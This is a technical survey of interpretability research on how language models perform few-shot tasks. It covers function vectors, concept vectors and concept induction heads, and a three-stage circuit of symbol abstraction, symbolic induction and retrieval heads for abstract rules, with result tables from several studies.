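Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how examples combine by computing a separate function vector for each prompt, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. They then blocked the final token's attention to all but one example and the query, which gave a vector for that example alone. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors, with one weight for each position in the prompt, had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vector, where 1 means the same direction. Injecting this sum recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. These results agree with the blending that Dong and colleagues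 derived for task vectors in their simplified network.

Wang and colleagues also built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. In a task of making letters uppercase, for instance, "B → B" could also be copying. The heads attended more to the examples that showed which task was intended, and this difference in attention grew when later examples could draw on earlier ones. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the vector's direction changed less and less as the number of examples rose from 4 to 10.

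Because the FV score ranks heads by how much they help, it leaves out heads that respond to the examples but favour the wrong answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found such "cancellers" in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using artificial rules that label pairs of digits A or B. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the helpful heads lowered the log-probability advantage of the right label by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups left it almost unchanged.

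Without the cancellers, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. But these models were poor at the tasks to begin with. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, and guessing gives about 50%. Wang also chose candidate heads by how directly their outputs favoured one label over the other, so they may not be the heads the FV score would select. The heads' roles also depended on the task, since one group of cancellers supported the right answer on the antonym task.

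### How much of a task the vector restores

Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 fairly simple tasks and tested GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2. The table averages results from six of these tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. It counts only queries the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so 100% would mean the vector restored all of the model's few-shot ability.

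| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled, with FV | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, with FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The zero-shot test is harder because the prompt contains only the query, with no clue to the kind of answer expected. With shuffled labels, the prompt provides those clues, so the vector only has to supply the relation. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 80.4% with shuffled labels and 46.1% zero-shot, while the largest Llama 2 reached 93.0% and 74.2%. In GPT-J, some vectors had little effect without examples, including those for synonyms and for naming an athlete's sport.

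Selecting heads mattered most when the prompt contained no examples. When Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's average hidden state instead of the function vector, the model scored 79.5% with shuffled labels but only 9.5% zero-shot. Hendel and colleagues got much better zero-shot results from a hidden state, but they overwrote the state at the final token instead of adding to it.

All these vectors came from prompts in one question-and-answer layout. To test whether they depended on that layout, Todd and colleagues tried GPT-J's vectors on 20 others with different labels and separators. Average accuracy with the vectors was 76.2% on prompts with shuffled labels and 40.0% zero-shot. This was lower than in the original layout but far above GPT-J's 32.3% and 6.2% without them.

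They also put query words into ordinary sentences, such as 'The word "x", means', and checked whether the right answer appeared in the next five tokens. Across five sentences, it did so 46–68% of the time with the antonym vector and at most 3% without it. Results varied more for other tasks, from 19% to 51% with the French vector and from 16% to 67% with the past-tense vector. Both did worst on "When I think of x, I usually". The French vector sometimes made GPT-J carry on in French after translating the word. This is somewhat expected, because in this test the vector was active at every generated token, not just the first.

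### Whether the vector only lists likely answers

A function vector might work simply by raising the logits of a whole class of words. If a vector for capital cities promoted every capital, the word "France" in the prompt could then select "Paris". Todd and colleagues converted GPT-J's vectors directly into next-token probabilities, and some of the results fit this idea. The top words for capitals were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and for past tenses they included "received" and "changed". The antonym vector instead gave words about opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the French vector gave mostly meaningless fragments.

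"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" tested whether the words a function vector decodes to are enough to reproduce its effect. It searched for a new vector that gave the original's top 100 words the same probabilities, then used it in place of the original on zero-shot prompts. A second version matched the probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

| Task | Function vector | Matching 100 words | Matching all words |
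|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital city | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The 100-word vectors matched the probabilities almost perfectly and still failed on most tasks. The main exception was capital cities, where a list of likely answers may account for much of the effect. The last column is harder to interpret. A vector in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, so matching 50,000 probabilities exactly would determine its direction almost completely. This version should therefore retain much more of the original vector's information than which words it makes most likely.

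Adding the capital-city vector to a prompt about South Africa also didn't promote all capitals equally. It raised the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, but that of "London" by only 1.3, even though "London" was among the vector's top words. The later layers must therefore combine the vector with the query. The vectors also stopped working when added in roughly the last third of the network, which supports this conclusion. If they raised the logits of the answers directly, adding them late should work just as well.

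Antonyms also show that the vector cannot be a fixed step from one word's representation to another's. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then adding it twice would return to the starting point. That means 2v = 0, so v = 0, and the two words would be identical. The same argument applies to any cyclic task. GPT-J's vector for "next item" turned "Sunday" into "Monday", "December" into "January" and "z" into "a", which repeated steps of a fixed size could not do. The vector must instead trigger computations in later layers that treat each input differently.

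### Adding vectors to combine tasks

If a function vector represents a task, adding and subtracting vectors might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, and combined them:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

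The subtraction should remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital", so the model should answer "Paris". The table compares the combined vector with one extracted directly from examples of the full task. Unlike the earlier results, the table includes queries that the model answers incorrectly when given examples.

| Task on the last item | GPT-J: few-shot | Direct FV | Combined FV | Llama 2 70B: few-shot | Direct FV | Combined FV |
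|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In GPT-J, the combined vector beat the direct one on seven of the eight tasks tested, and it also beat few-shot prompting on capital cities. In Llama 2 70B, it was never worse than the direct vector. But in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it did worse on three tasks, including capital cities, where it scored 37% compared with 73% for the direct vector. The French task failed in every model.

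Each of the eight combinations pairs a choice of item with an operation on that item. Todd and colleagues suggest that different parts of the model may handle the two, which would make such tasks unusually easy to combine. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) instead describes combining two operations on the same word. It adds a vector for antonyms to one for French translation, so that the model should give the opposite of an English word in French. The sum worked reasonably well, though less well than a vector trained on the combined task. However, the two added vectors were also trained, so they may combine more easily than vectors extracted from heads.

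### The same task in a different format

Todd and colleagues took vectors from one prompt layout and used them in others. This shows that a vector can work in a new layout, but not that the model would form the same vector there. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether models form the same vector across layouts and found that they largely do not.

They used seven relations, including antonym, cause and effect, and translation, and wrote 50 prompts for each relation in three formats. Two formats were open-ended, one in English and one in French or Spanish, and the third was multiple choice in English. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They computed FV scores over all the formats, so that the choice of heads would not favour any one format, and then built a function vector for each prompt.

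In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by question format instead of by relation. Their average cosine similarity was 0.90 within a format, whether open-ended or multiple choice, while vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular across the two formats. The vectors still separated by format when Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the answer was a word, as in the open-ended prompts, instead of a letter. The difference in answer type therefore can't be the only cause of the separation.

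Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that do represent a relation in the same way across formats. For each head, they made a table of the cosine similarities between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They scored the head by the rank correlation between this table and a second one, which held a 1 for each pair that shared a relation and a 0 for every other pair, whatever the format. This technique, called representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

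Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though some trace of format remained, with an average similarity of 0.55 within one type of question. In all four models, the two kinds of vector shared none of their top five heads. There was some overlap further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, 28 heads were in the top 100 for both kinds, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

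### Steering with the two kinds of vector

To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. The models usually kept translating, and the added vector was meant to switch them to the first relation. The table shows the tokens that gained the most probability, in percentage points, when Llama 3.1 70B received antonym vectors for the query "salty". Without a vector, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%.

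| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector promoted "sweet" each time. The pattern across all relations was similar but less clear-cut. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the source prompts. Concept vectors extracted from English prompts led to Spanish antonyms on Spanish prompts, so they don't seem to fix the output language.

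Concept vectors did almost nothing in zero-shot prompts, so they could strengthen a relation that the examples already showed but not introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues also repeated the FV-score procedure with average activations taken from one prompt format and patched into another. This still found several of the original function-vector heads but none of the top concept-vector heads. The heads with the most abstract representations therefore seem to contribute little to few-shot answers, at least when patched one at a time. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect a relation for other heads to carry out, or may belong to a backup circuit.

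### How abstract a function vector is

Patching across formats also suggests that function vectors share more than their cosine similarities imply. When Opiełka and colleagues patched averages from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones, the best head raised the right answer's probability by 0.23. This should not have worked if the two formats had nothing in common in these heads. Vectors can share a component even when their cosine similarity is low. For example, two vectors of length 1 that share a component of length 0.3 and are otherwise perpendicular have a similarity of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Patching in the other direction raised the right answer's probability by at most 0.02, perhaps because a multiple-choice prompt also requires the model to find the answer's letter.

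The strength of the intervention may also help explain why the bracket came out so strongly. The steering experiments on Llama 3.1 70B used vectors from five heads, scaled to ten times their natural size, whereas Todd and colleagues summed more heads and did not scale up the result. Scaling up a vector also scales up its format component. This would not explain the similarity results, which involved no steering.

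A function vector is thus abstract in that it works on words that were not in the prompts it came from, and in sentences that look nothing like those prompts. It is less abstract with respect to how the prompt poses the task. Opiełka and colleagues describe this as the difference between "antonym in multiple-choice format" and "antonym".

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In place of shuffled labels, they used uninformative text of similar length and probability. Adding these vectors raised the best models' zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared only 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter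 Llama 3.1. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, which could mean that they carry different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well.

These results don't rule out a common representation that also affects behaviour, because the FV score tests heads one at a time and can miss heads that work only in combination. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead converted each head's output into words and kept the heads whose words described the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "cities" for capitals. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, on average 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions and examples, and most were not function-vector heads. The selection rule was lenient, because a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched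 a prepared list in at least 10% of prompts.

Patching provides stronger evidence. When Yang and colleagues inserted the average outputs of these heads into prompts the model had failed zero-shot, averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task. Averages from a related task did not have the same effect. A model can therefore have a task representation that is common to instructions and examples and influences its answers, even if the function vector captures little of it.

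## Concept induction heads, which copy whole words and meanings

A function vector can make a model translate, but the model also has to bring the word to where it writes the answer. Token induction heads are poorly suited to this. Suppose a French list contains "pommes de terre", which might take four tokens, and the model has to write "potatoes", which takes two ("pot" and "atoes"). If the French phrase starts with the tokens "p" and "ommes", a token induction head would promote "p" and then "ommes". But "ommes" has no English counterpart, so the model can't translate the phrase one token at a time.

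In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that seem to copy the meaning of a whole word at once, which they called concept induction heads. The title refers to a psychological theory that people read either by turning letters into sounds or by recognising a whole word.

Earlier work had already connected induction heads with meaning. Olsson and colleagues observed a head attending to the word whose translation should come next, and Ren and colleagues (2024) described "semantic induction heads", which encode syntactic and semantic relations between different words. Feucht and colleagues instead looked for heads that copy one complete word from an earlier position to a later one.

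### Finding heads that carry a whole word

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces that mean little by themselves, such as "card" and "inals". Earlier research found that models tend to assemble the meaning of such a word at its last token, so a head could copy the whole word from there. Feucht and colleagues reasoned that a head that copies a whole word should help the model predict the word's second token as well as its first.

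Their example is "waxwing", a bird whose name splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The test has four steps:

1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing". After a line break, repeat the random tokens and add only "w". With two random tokens, this clean prompt could be "foo bar waxwing", then "foo bar w".
2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens. The second line stays the same, but "waxwing" no longer appears anywhere.
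3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, replacing one head's output at the last "bar" with its output from the clean run.
4. Record how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

The next token to copy at "bar" is "w". A head that copies only this token carries no information about "ax", so patching it should make little difference in step 4. A head that carries all of "waxwing" can still help predict the tokens after "w".

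If c₂ is the second token of a word or name, then

concept copying score of h = average of [P(c₂ | corrupted prompt, output of h patched at "bar") − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)]

The token copying score replaces the word with random tokens r₁, r₂, … and measures the first of them:

token copying score of h = average of [P(r₁ | corrupted prompt, output of h patched at "bar") − P(r₁ | corrupted prompt)]

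Feucht and colleagues computed the concept and token scores of every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. For the concepts, they used 1,024 names and terms from a dataset of factual statements. Most of the heads with the highest concept scores were not among those with the highest token scores. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b.

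A head could also raise the probability of "ax" by copying several tokens in a row, whether or not they form a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second *random* token, r₂. Some heads raised its probability, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names and terms.

All these effects are small. The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next head scored about a tenth as high. The best FV score in GPT-J was almost 50 times higher. One likely reason is that the patch changes the residual stream at "bar", while the measurement comes one position later, at "w", and the information can only get there through attention in a later layer.

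For the same reason, a head in the last layer always has a concept copying score of exactly zero, whatever it copies. The token copying score doesn't have this limit because it measures the prediction at "bar" itself. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mainly in early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The design of the scores probably explains part of this difference.

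### Where the two kinds of head attend

If concept heads copy whole words, they should attend to the end of a word, where the model has assembled its meaning. Feucht and colleagues use the example "the false azure in the windowpane", whose last word splits into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its top token heads attend to "window" and its top concept heads attend to "ane".

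Two attention scores measure this, again on repeated random tokens. The next-token matching score corresponds to the induction score. The last-token matching score is a head's attention to the final token of a name or term. Both scores weight attention by the length of the value vector at each position, because heads often place spare attention on a token whose value vector contributes almost nothing.

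In Llama-2-7b, the token copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with next-token matching, and the concept copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with last-token matching. Both correlations were significant in all four models. However, a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19% of the variation between heads, so attention to the end of a word is typical of concept induction heads but not a reliable way to identify them.

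Some heads do both kinds of copying. The head with the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b also gave considerable attention to the ends of words, and some concept heads attended to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a word.

### Removing each group of heads

Because the scores are small, much of the evidence comes from disabling many heads together. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, then a second list with translations of the first nine. The model had to supply the tenth translation, and its answer counted as correct if the first token was right. In other versions, the second list contained synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies. In the "nonsense" version, each item was a string of random tokens.

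They ranked the heads by each score and mean-ablated progressively more of them, replacing each head's output with its average over 1,024 ordinary documents. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Without top token heads | Without top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
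| Capitalising words | Little change | Little change |

The first two rows give the main evidence for separate routes, because each ablation damaged a task that the other left mostly intact. If one group mattered more to the model in general, removing it should have hurt both kinds of task. The third row is also consistent with separate routes, because a model can copy an English word either token by token or as a unit.

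The division was less clean in the other models. In Llama-3-8b, capitalisation seemed to depend on a mixture of both groups. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also hurt nonsense copying. The results were least clear in Pythia-6.9b, where removing *token* heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms too. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation, but they noted that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and that its two kinds of copying might not have fully separated. This is still a guess, because the study covers only four models and they also differ in other ways.

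The separation in Llama-2-7b was also weaker for single-token words. Removing concept heads impaired translation less for single-token French words than for longer ones. This makes sense because the next token in a single-token word is also the end of the word, so a token head that attends there could pick up the meaning as well as the spelling.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

People with deep dyslexia can understand written words but make errors of meaning when they read aloud. One patient read "canary" as "parrot". Feucht and colleagues produced a loosely similar effect in language models by removing the 32 heads with the highest token copying scores and asking the models to repeat a sentence.

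The sentence began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". Llama-2-7b now changed "comments to" to "comments on", left out "not without pleasure", and replaced "in many cases" with "many times". It kept the unusual image at the end, in which the writer borrows "opalescent light" from a poet's "fiery orb", but changed the word order. Given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line list comprehension that did the same thing. The other three models made errors when they rewrote the code.

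These are individual examples, and the results depend on how many heads are removed. Pythia-6.9b lost most of the sentence's content without its top 32 token heads, but copied it almost word for word when only 16 were removed. The longer examples suggest that concept heads are not always enough for copying English. Without their top 32 token heads, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b failed to repeat any words from a ten-word list. The main ablation test was easier because the prompt contained nine of the ten answers and the model had to predict only the first token of the last one.

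### Moving a meaning between languages

Feucht and colleagues tested what information concept heads carry by patching the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another. Each prompt contained five example translations, followed by a new word for Llama-2-7b to translate. The first prompt was Spanish to Italian, and the second was Japanese to Chinese with a different new word.

They recorded the outputs of the top concept heads at the final token of the Spanish–Italian prompt and inserted them at the same place in the Japanese–Chinese one. This changed which word the model translated but not the language of its answer. When the Spanish word was "niño" ("child"), the model could then answer with the Chinese word for "child". If the heads had carried the Italian answer, "bambino", the model should have produced that instead.

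Patching 80 heads, about 8% of the total, had the strongest effect. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, reports a success rate of almost 40%, close to the model's own accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese. The scoring was somewhat lenient because it accepted answers that contained a correct translation or were part of one.

The method worked less well when the patch went from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one. With the same two prompts, patching function-vector heads instead often changed the output language to English but kept the word's meaning.

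The experiment shows that the model can express the transplanted meaning in a language other than that of the source prompt. This is a weaker claim than Feucht and colleagues make when they describe the heads' outputs as independent of language. The representation could still be closer to English than to Spanish or Chinese, and they acknowledge that this is likely, since these models were trained mostly on English text.

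### Using the heads to separate meaning from spelling

The weights of a concept head determine what it would add to the residual stream if it put all its attention on one position. Feucht and colleagues combined these weights into a "concept lens", a matrix that picks out from any hidden state the information that concept heads would copy:

L = Σ O(h) V(h), summed over the top concept heads h

V(h) turns a hidden state into the head's value vector, and O(h) turns that value into the head's output. Multiplying a hidden state by L and converting the result into logits gives a list of words. On the paper's project page, Feucht and colleagues apply this to the token "inals" in "cardinals". The resulting words concern sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt.

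Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the lens to revisit a well-known result about word vectors. The 2013 paper that introduced word2vec reported that adding and subtracting these vectors could solve analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "Greece" from the one for "Athens" and adding the one for "China" should give a vector close to "Beijing". With ordinary hidden states from Llama-2-7b, this worked only 47% of the time.

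Information about spelling can interfere. Suppose a vector has three entries: whether the word names a capital city, whether it is Chinese, and the position of its first letter in the alphabet.

| Word | Capital | Chinese | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Athens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Beijing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Athens − Greece + China gives (1, 1, −3). The first two entries match Beijing's, but the third puts the result 5 units from Beijing and about 4.1 from Athens, so the nearest word is Athens, which is wrong. Without the third entry, the result is exactly Beijing. The concept lens should have a similar effect by reducing the parts of a hidden state that don't concern meaning.

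For each analogy, the researchers placed the words after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the hidden state at each word's last token. They multiplied these states by the matrix L, built from the top 80 concept heads, then did the arithmetic on the results and looked for the nearest word. Multiplying by L raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. On capital cities, the method did as well as the model itself did with five examples in its prompt.

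A "token lens", built in the same way from token induction heads, worked better for analogies about the form of a word, such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing". Feucht and colleagues report accuracies of around 80% with this lens and 30% with the original hidden states. Plural nouns worked with either lens. Plural verb forms, such as "searches", worked only with the token lens, perhaps because they depend more on grammatical agreement than on meaning.

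This supports the distinction between the two kinds of head. Feucht and colleagues selected the heads by their effects on copying, but the heads' weights also separated meaning from spelling in the analogy test, which involves no copying from a prompt. Adding up the weights of all heads worked less well on most of the word2vec tasks, so the choice of heads mattered.

The test was fairly limited, however, because it used only one model and the nearest word had to come from the task's own list. "Beijing" therefore only had to be closer than the other countries and capitals. The method worked poorly for many other relations and failed on opposites, as expected of any method that adds a fixed step. For some other tasks, the nearest word was often one of the words already in the sum.

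The word "subspaces" in the title is also a little imprecise, because neither lens restricts hidden states to a smaller set of directions. With 80 heads, each matrix has full rank. Keeping only the 256 strongest of 4,096 directions left accuracy about the same. This suggests that a much smaller space is enough for these analogies, though discarding the weaker directions has no clear benefit.

### Heads that connect people with pronouns

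*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) applies the idea of two copying routes to pronouns. In one prompt, a technician uses "he" and a customer, mentioned later, uses "she". The model must then produce a pronoun for the technician. It can retrieve the pronoun linked to the technician, or it can repeat the most recent pronoun and wrongly produce "she". Trinley and colleagues expected the first strategy to rely on concept-level copying, which would treat the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, and the second to rely on token-level copying.

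To find heads for the first route, they took each head's output from a prompt where the technician came first and patched it into a prompt where the customer came first. They kept the heads that most raised the probability of the technician's pronoun, then zeroed them on 50 new prompts. The last column gives the change from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Heads zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
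|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94% | 16% | −7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80% | 16% | 0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98% | 70% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88% | 30% | −7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98% | 86% | −2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100% | 96% | −4 points |

A few heads matter a great deal in some models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the selected heads mattered no more than random ones. Trinley and colleagues attribute this to a route that is spread over more heads.

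They found no comparably small group for token-level copying. In OLMo-2-1B, accuracy on this test fell from 80% to 44% only after they zeroed 72 heads, and even zeroing 72 random heads lowered it by 22 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing a single head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. They interpret this as a sign that the two routes compete.

The token-level search may not have selected the intended heads, though. In the paper's example, the prompt that supplies the head's output mentions "he" last, but the score rewards heads that promote "she". A head that copied the latest pronoun would promote "he" and receive a low score. The results therefore provide little evidence about how models repeat recent pronouns, or whether this competes with concept-level copying.

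The concept-level results are more convincing, but they may involve different heads from those that copy "waxwing". Trinley and colleagues selected their heads on pronoun prompts and did not compute Feucht and colleagues' concept copying score. The pronouns they tested were single tokens, for which the original ablations separated the two routes less clearly.

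## Symbol abstraction heads and the three-stage circuit for abstract rules

Some patterns depend on neither the spelling nor the meaning of words. One example is the prompt "lamp ^ river ^ lamp / spoon ^ cloud ^ spoon / chair ^ apple ^", where each slash stands for a line break. The next word should be "chair", because the third word in each line repeats the first. Researchers write this rule as ABA. In the ABB rule, the third word repeats the second.

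A token induction head would not produce the answer, "chair". At the final "^", it would match earlier copies of "^" and promote the words that followed them, which are all the words in the prompt except "chair". Concept induction heads don't help either, because nothing about the meaning of "chair" makes it the right answer.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Llama-3.1 70B solves such prompts in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head. The researchers filled the patterns with randomly chosen English tokens, so the model could not rely on which words usually occur together. Given two examples, it completed the third line correctly 95% of the time. In a 1999 study, psychologists had tested seven-month-old infants on the same kind of pattern and took the results as evidence that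 people process abstract symbols.

### One prompt through the three stages

The letters A and B are roles. In the first line of the prompt, "lamp" has role A and "river" has role B.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work out the role of the third word in each example. At the second "lamp", the head's query matches the key at the first "lamp". A copying head would now fetch the word, but the value in a symbol abstraction head carries only the word's position in its line. The head therefore records "same as the first word", which amounts to role A. It does the same at the second "spoon".
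2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, predict the next role. From the final "^", they attend to the third word of each earlier line, where the first stage recorded role A. They add to the residual stream at the final "^" that the next word should also have role A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, turn the role back into a word. Their query at the final "^" contains role A, which matches the key at "chair" in the unfinished line. The value there carries the word itself, so the head raises the logit of "chair". (Work on long contexts uses the name "retrieval head" for something else.)

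A small calculation shows how the first stage can discard the word. Suppose the value at the first word of a line is always (1, 0) and the value at the second is always (0, 1). In an ABA line, the head might put 90% of its attention on the first word and 10% on the second, which gives

0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1)

In an ABB line, the weights would be reversed and the output would be (0.1, 0.9). The words affect where the head attends but don't appear in its output. Yang and colleagues took this idea from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose values are fixed vectors that don't depend on the input.

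The last stage also needs a link between "chair" and role A. The unfinished line has no repeated words, so the model can assign this role only from the word's position. Yang and colleagues assumed that the model adds a vector for the role to the residual stream at "chair". Earlier work found a similar mechanism that links people or objects to their attributes.

### Separating a role from the word that fills it

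In an ordinary ABA prompt, a head that carries "role A" and a head that carries "chair" lead to the same answer. Yang and colleagues told these heads apart using two pairs of prompts, patching activations from the second prompt in each pair into the first.

| | Role pair | Word pair |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | lamp river lamp / spoon cloud spoon / chair apple | lamp river lamp / spoon cloud spoon / chair apple |
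| Its answer | chair | chair |
| Second prompt | river lamp lamp / cloud spoon spoon / apple chair | lamp river lamp / spoon cloud spoon / apple chair |
| Its answer | chair | apple |
| Answer after patching a role | apple | chair |
| Answer after patching a word | chair | apple |

The two prompts in the role pair follow different rules but have the same answer. If the patch transfers the ABB rule to the first prompt, the model should apply it to "chair apple" and answer "apple". Neither prompt normally produces this answer, so a head that only passed on the second prompt's answer could not cause the change. The word pair keeps the rule fixed and changes the answer, so patching a role should have no effect there.

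Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each patch with a causal mediation score. For the pairs above, where the expected new answer is "apple", it is

s = [logit(apple) − logit(chair)] with the patch − [logit(apple) − logit(chair)] without it

For example, suppose the logits are normally 9 for "apple" and 12 for "chair", a difference of −3. If the patch changes them to 9.4 and 11.6, the difference becomes −2.2 and the score is 0.8. The model would still answer "chair", but the patch has moved it towards "apple".

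To find symbol abstraction heads, they used the role pair and patched each head at the third word of both examples. These words, "lamp" and "spoon", are the same in the two prompts, and only their roles differ. To find symbolic induction heads, they used the same pair but patched at the final "^". To find retrieval heads, they patched at the same position but used the word pair. Each analysis used 200 prompts, half for each rule.

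Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so some would score well by chance. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues randomly swapped the patched and unpatched results 5,000 times and recomputed the scores each time. They kept only heads whose real scores exceeded a threshold that had a less than 5% chance of being passed by any head through luck alone.

Fairly few heads passed, and they appeared in the predicted order: symbol abstraction in early layers, symbolic induction in middle layers and retrieval in late layers. The highest scores were only about 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads and about 1 for the other two kinds, which suggests that the model combines contributions from many heads.

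### What the heads attend to and represent

The patching results show that these heads affect the answer, but not how. Yang and colleagues checked where the heads attended, and the patterns largely matched the proposal. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third word of an example to the first word in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final "^" to the third word of each example. Retrieval heads attended from the final "^" to "chair" under ABA and to the second word of the unfinished line under ABB. The first two patterns were sharper for the second example than for the first.

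They then examined the heads' queries, keys, values and outputs with representational similarity analysis, the technique that Opiełka and colleagues used to find concept vectors. For each of 40 sets of words, they wrote four prompts in which the same words took different roles. A vector that represents a role should be similar across prompts that share the role, even if the words differ, while one that represents a word should be similar wherever that word is involved. The table shows how strongly the measured similarities correlated with each prediction.

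| Kind of head | Vector | Match with roles | Match with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Query | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Symbol abstraction | Key | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Symbol abstraction | Value | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Symbol abstraction | Output | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Query | – | – |
| Symbolic induction | Key | – | – |
| Symbolic induction | Value | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | Output | 0.69 | 0.03 |
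| Retrieval | Query | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval | Key | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Retrieval | Value | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval | Output | 0.11 | 0.35 |

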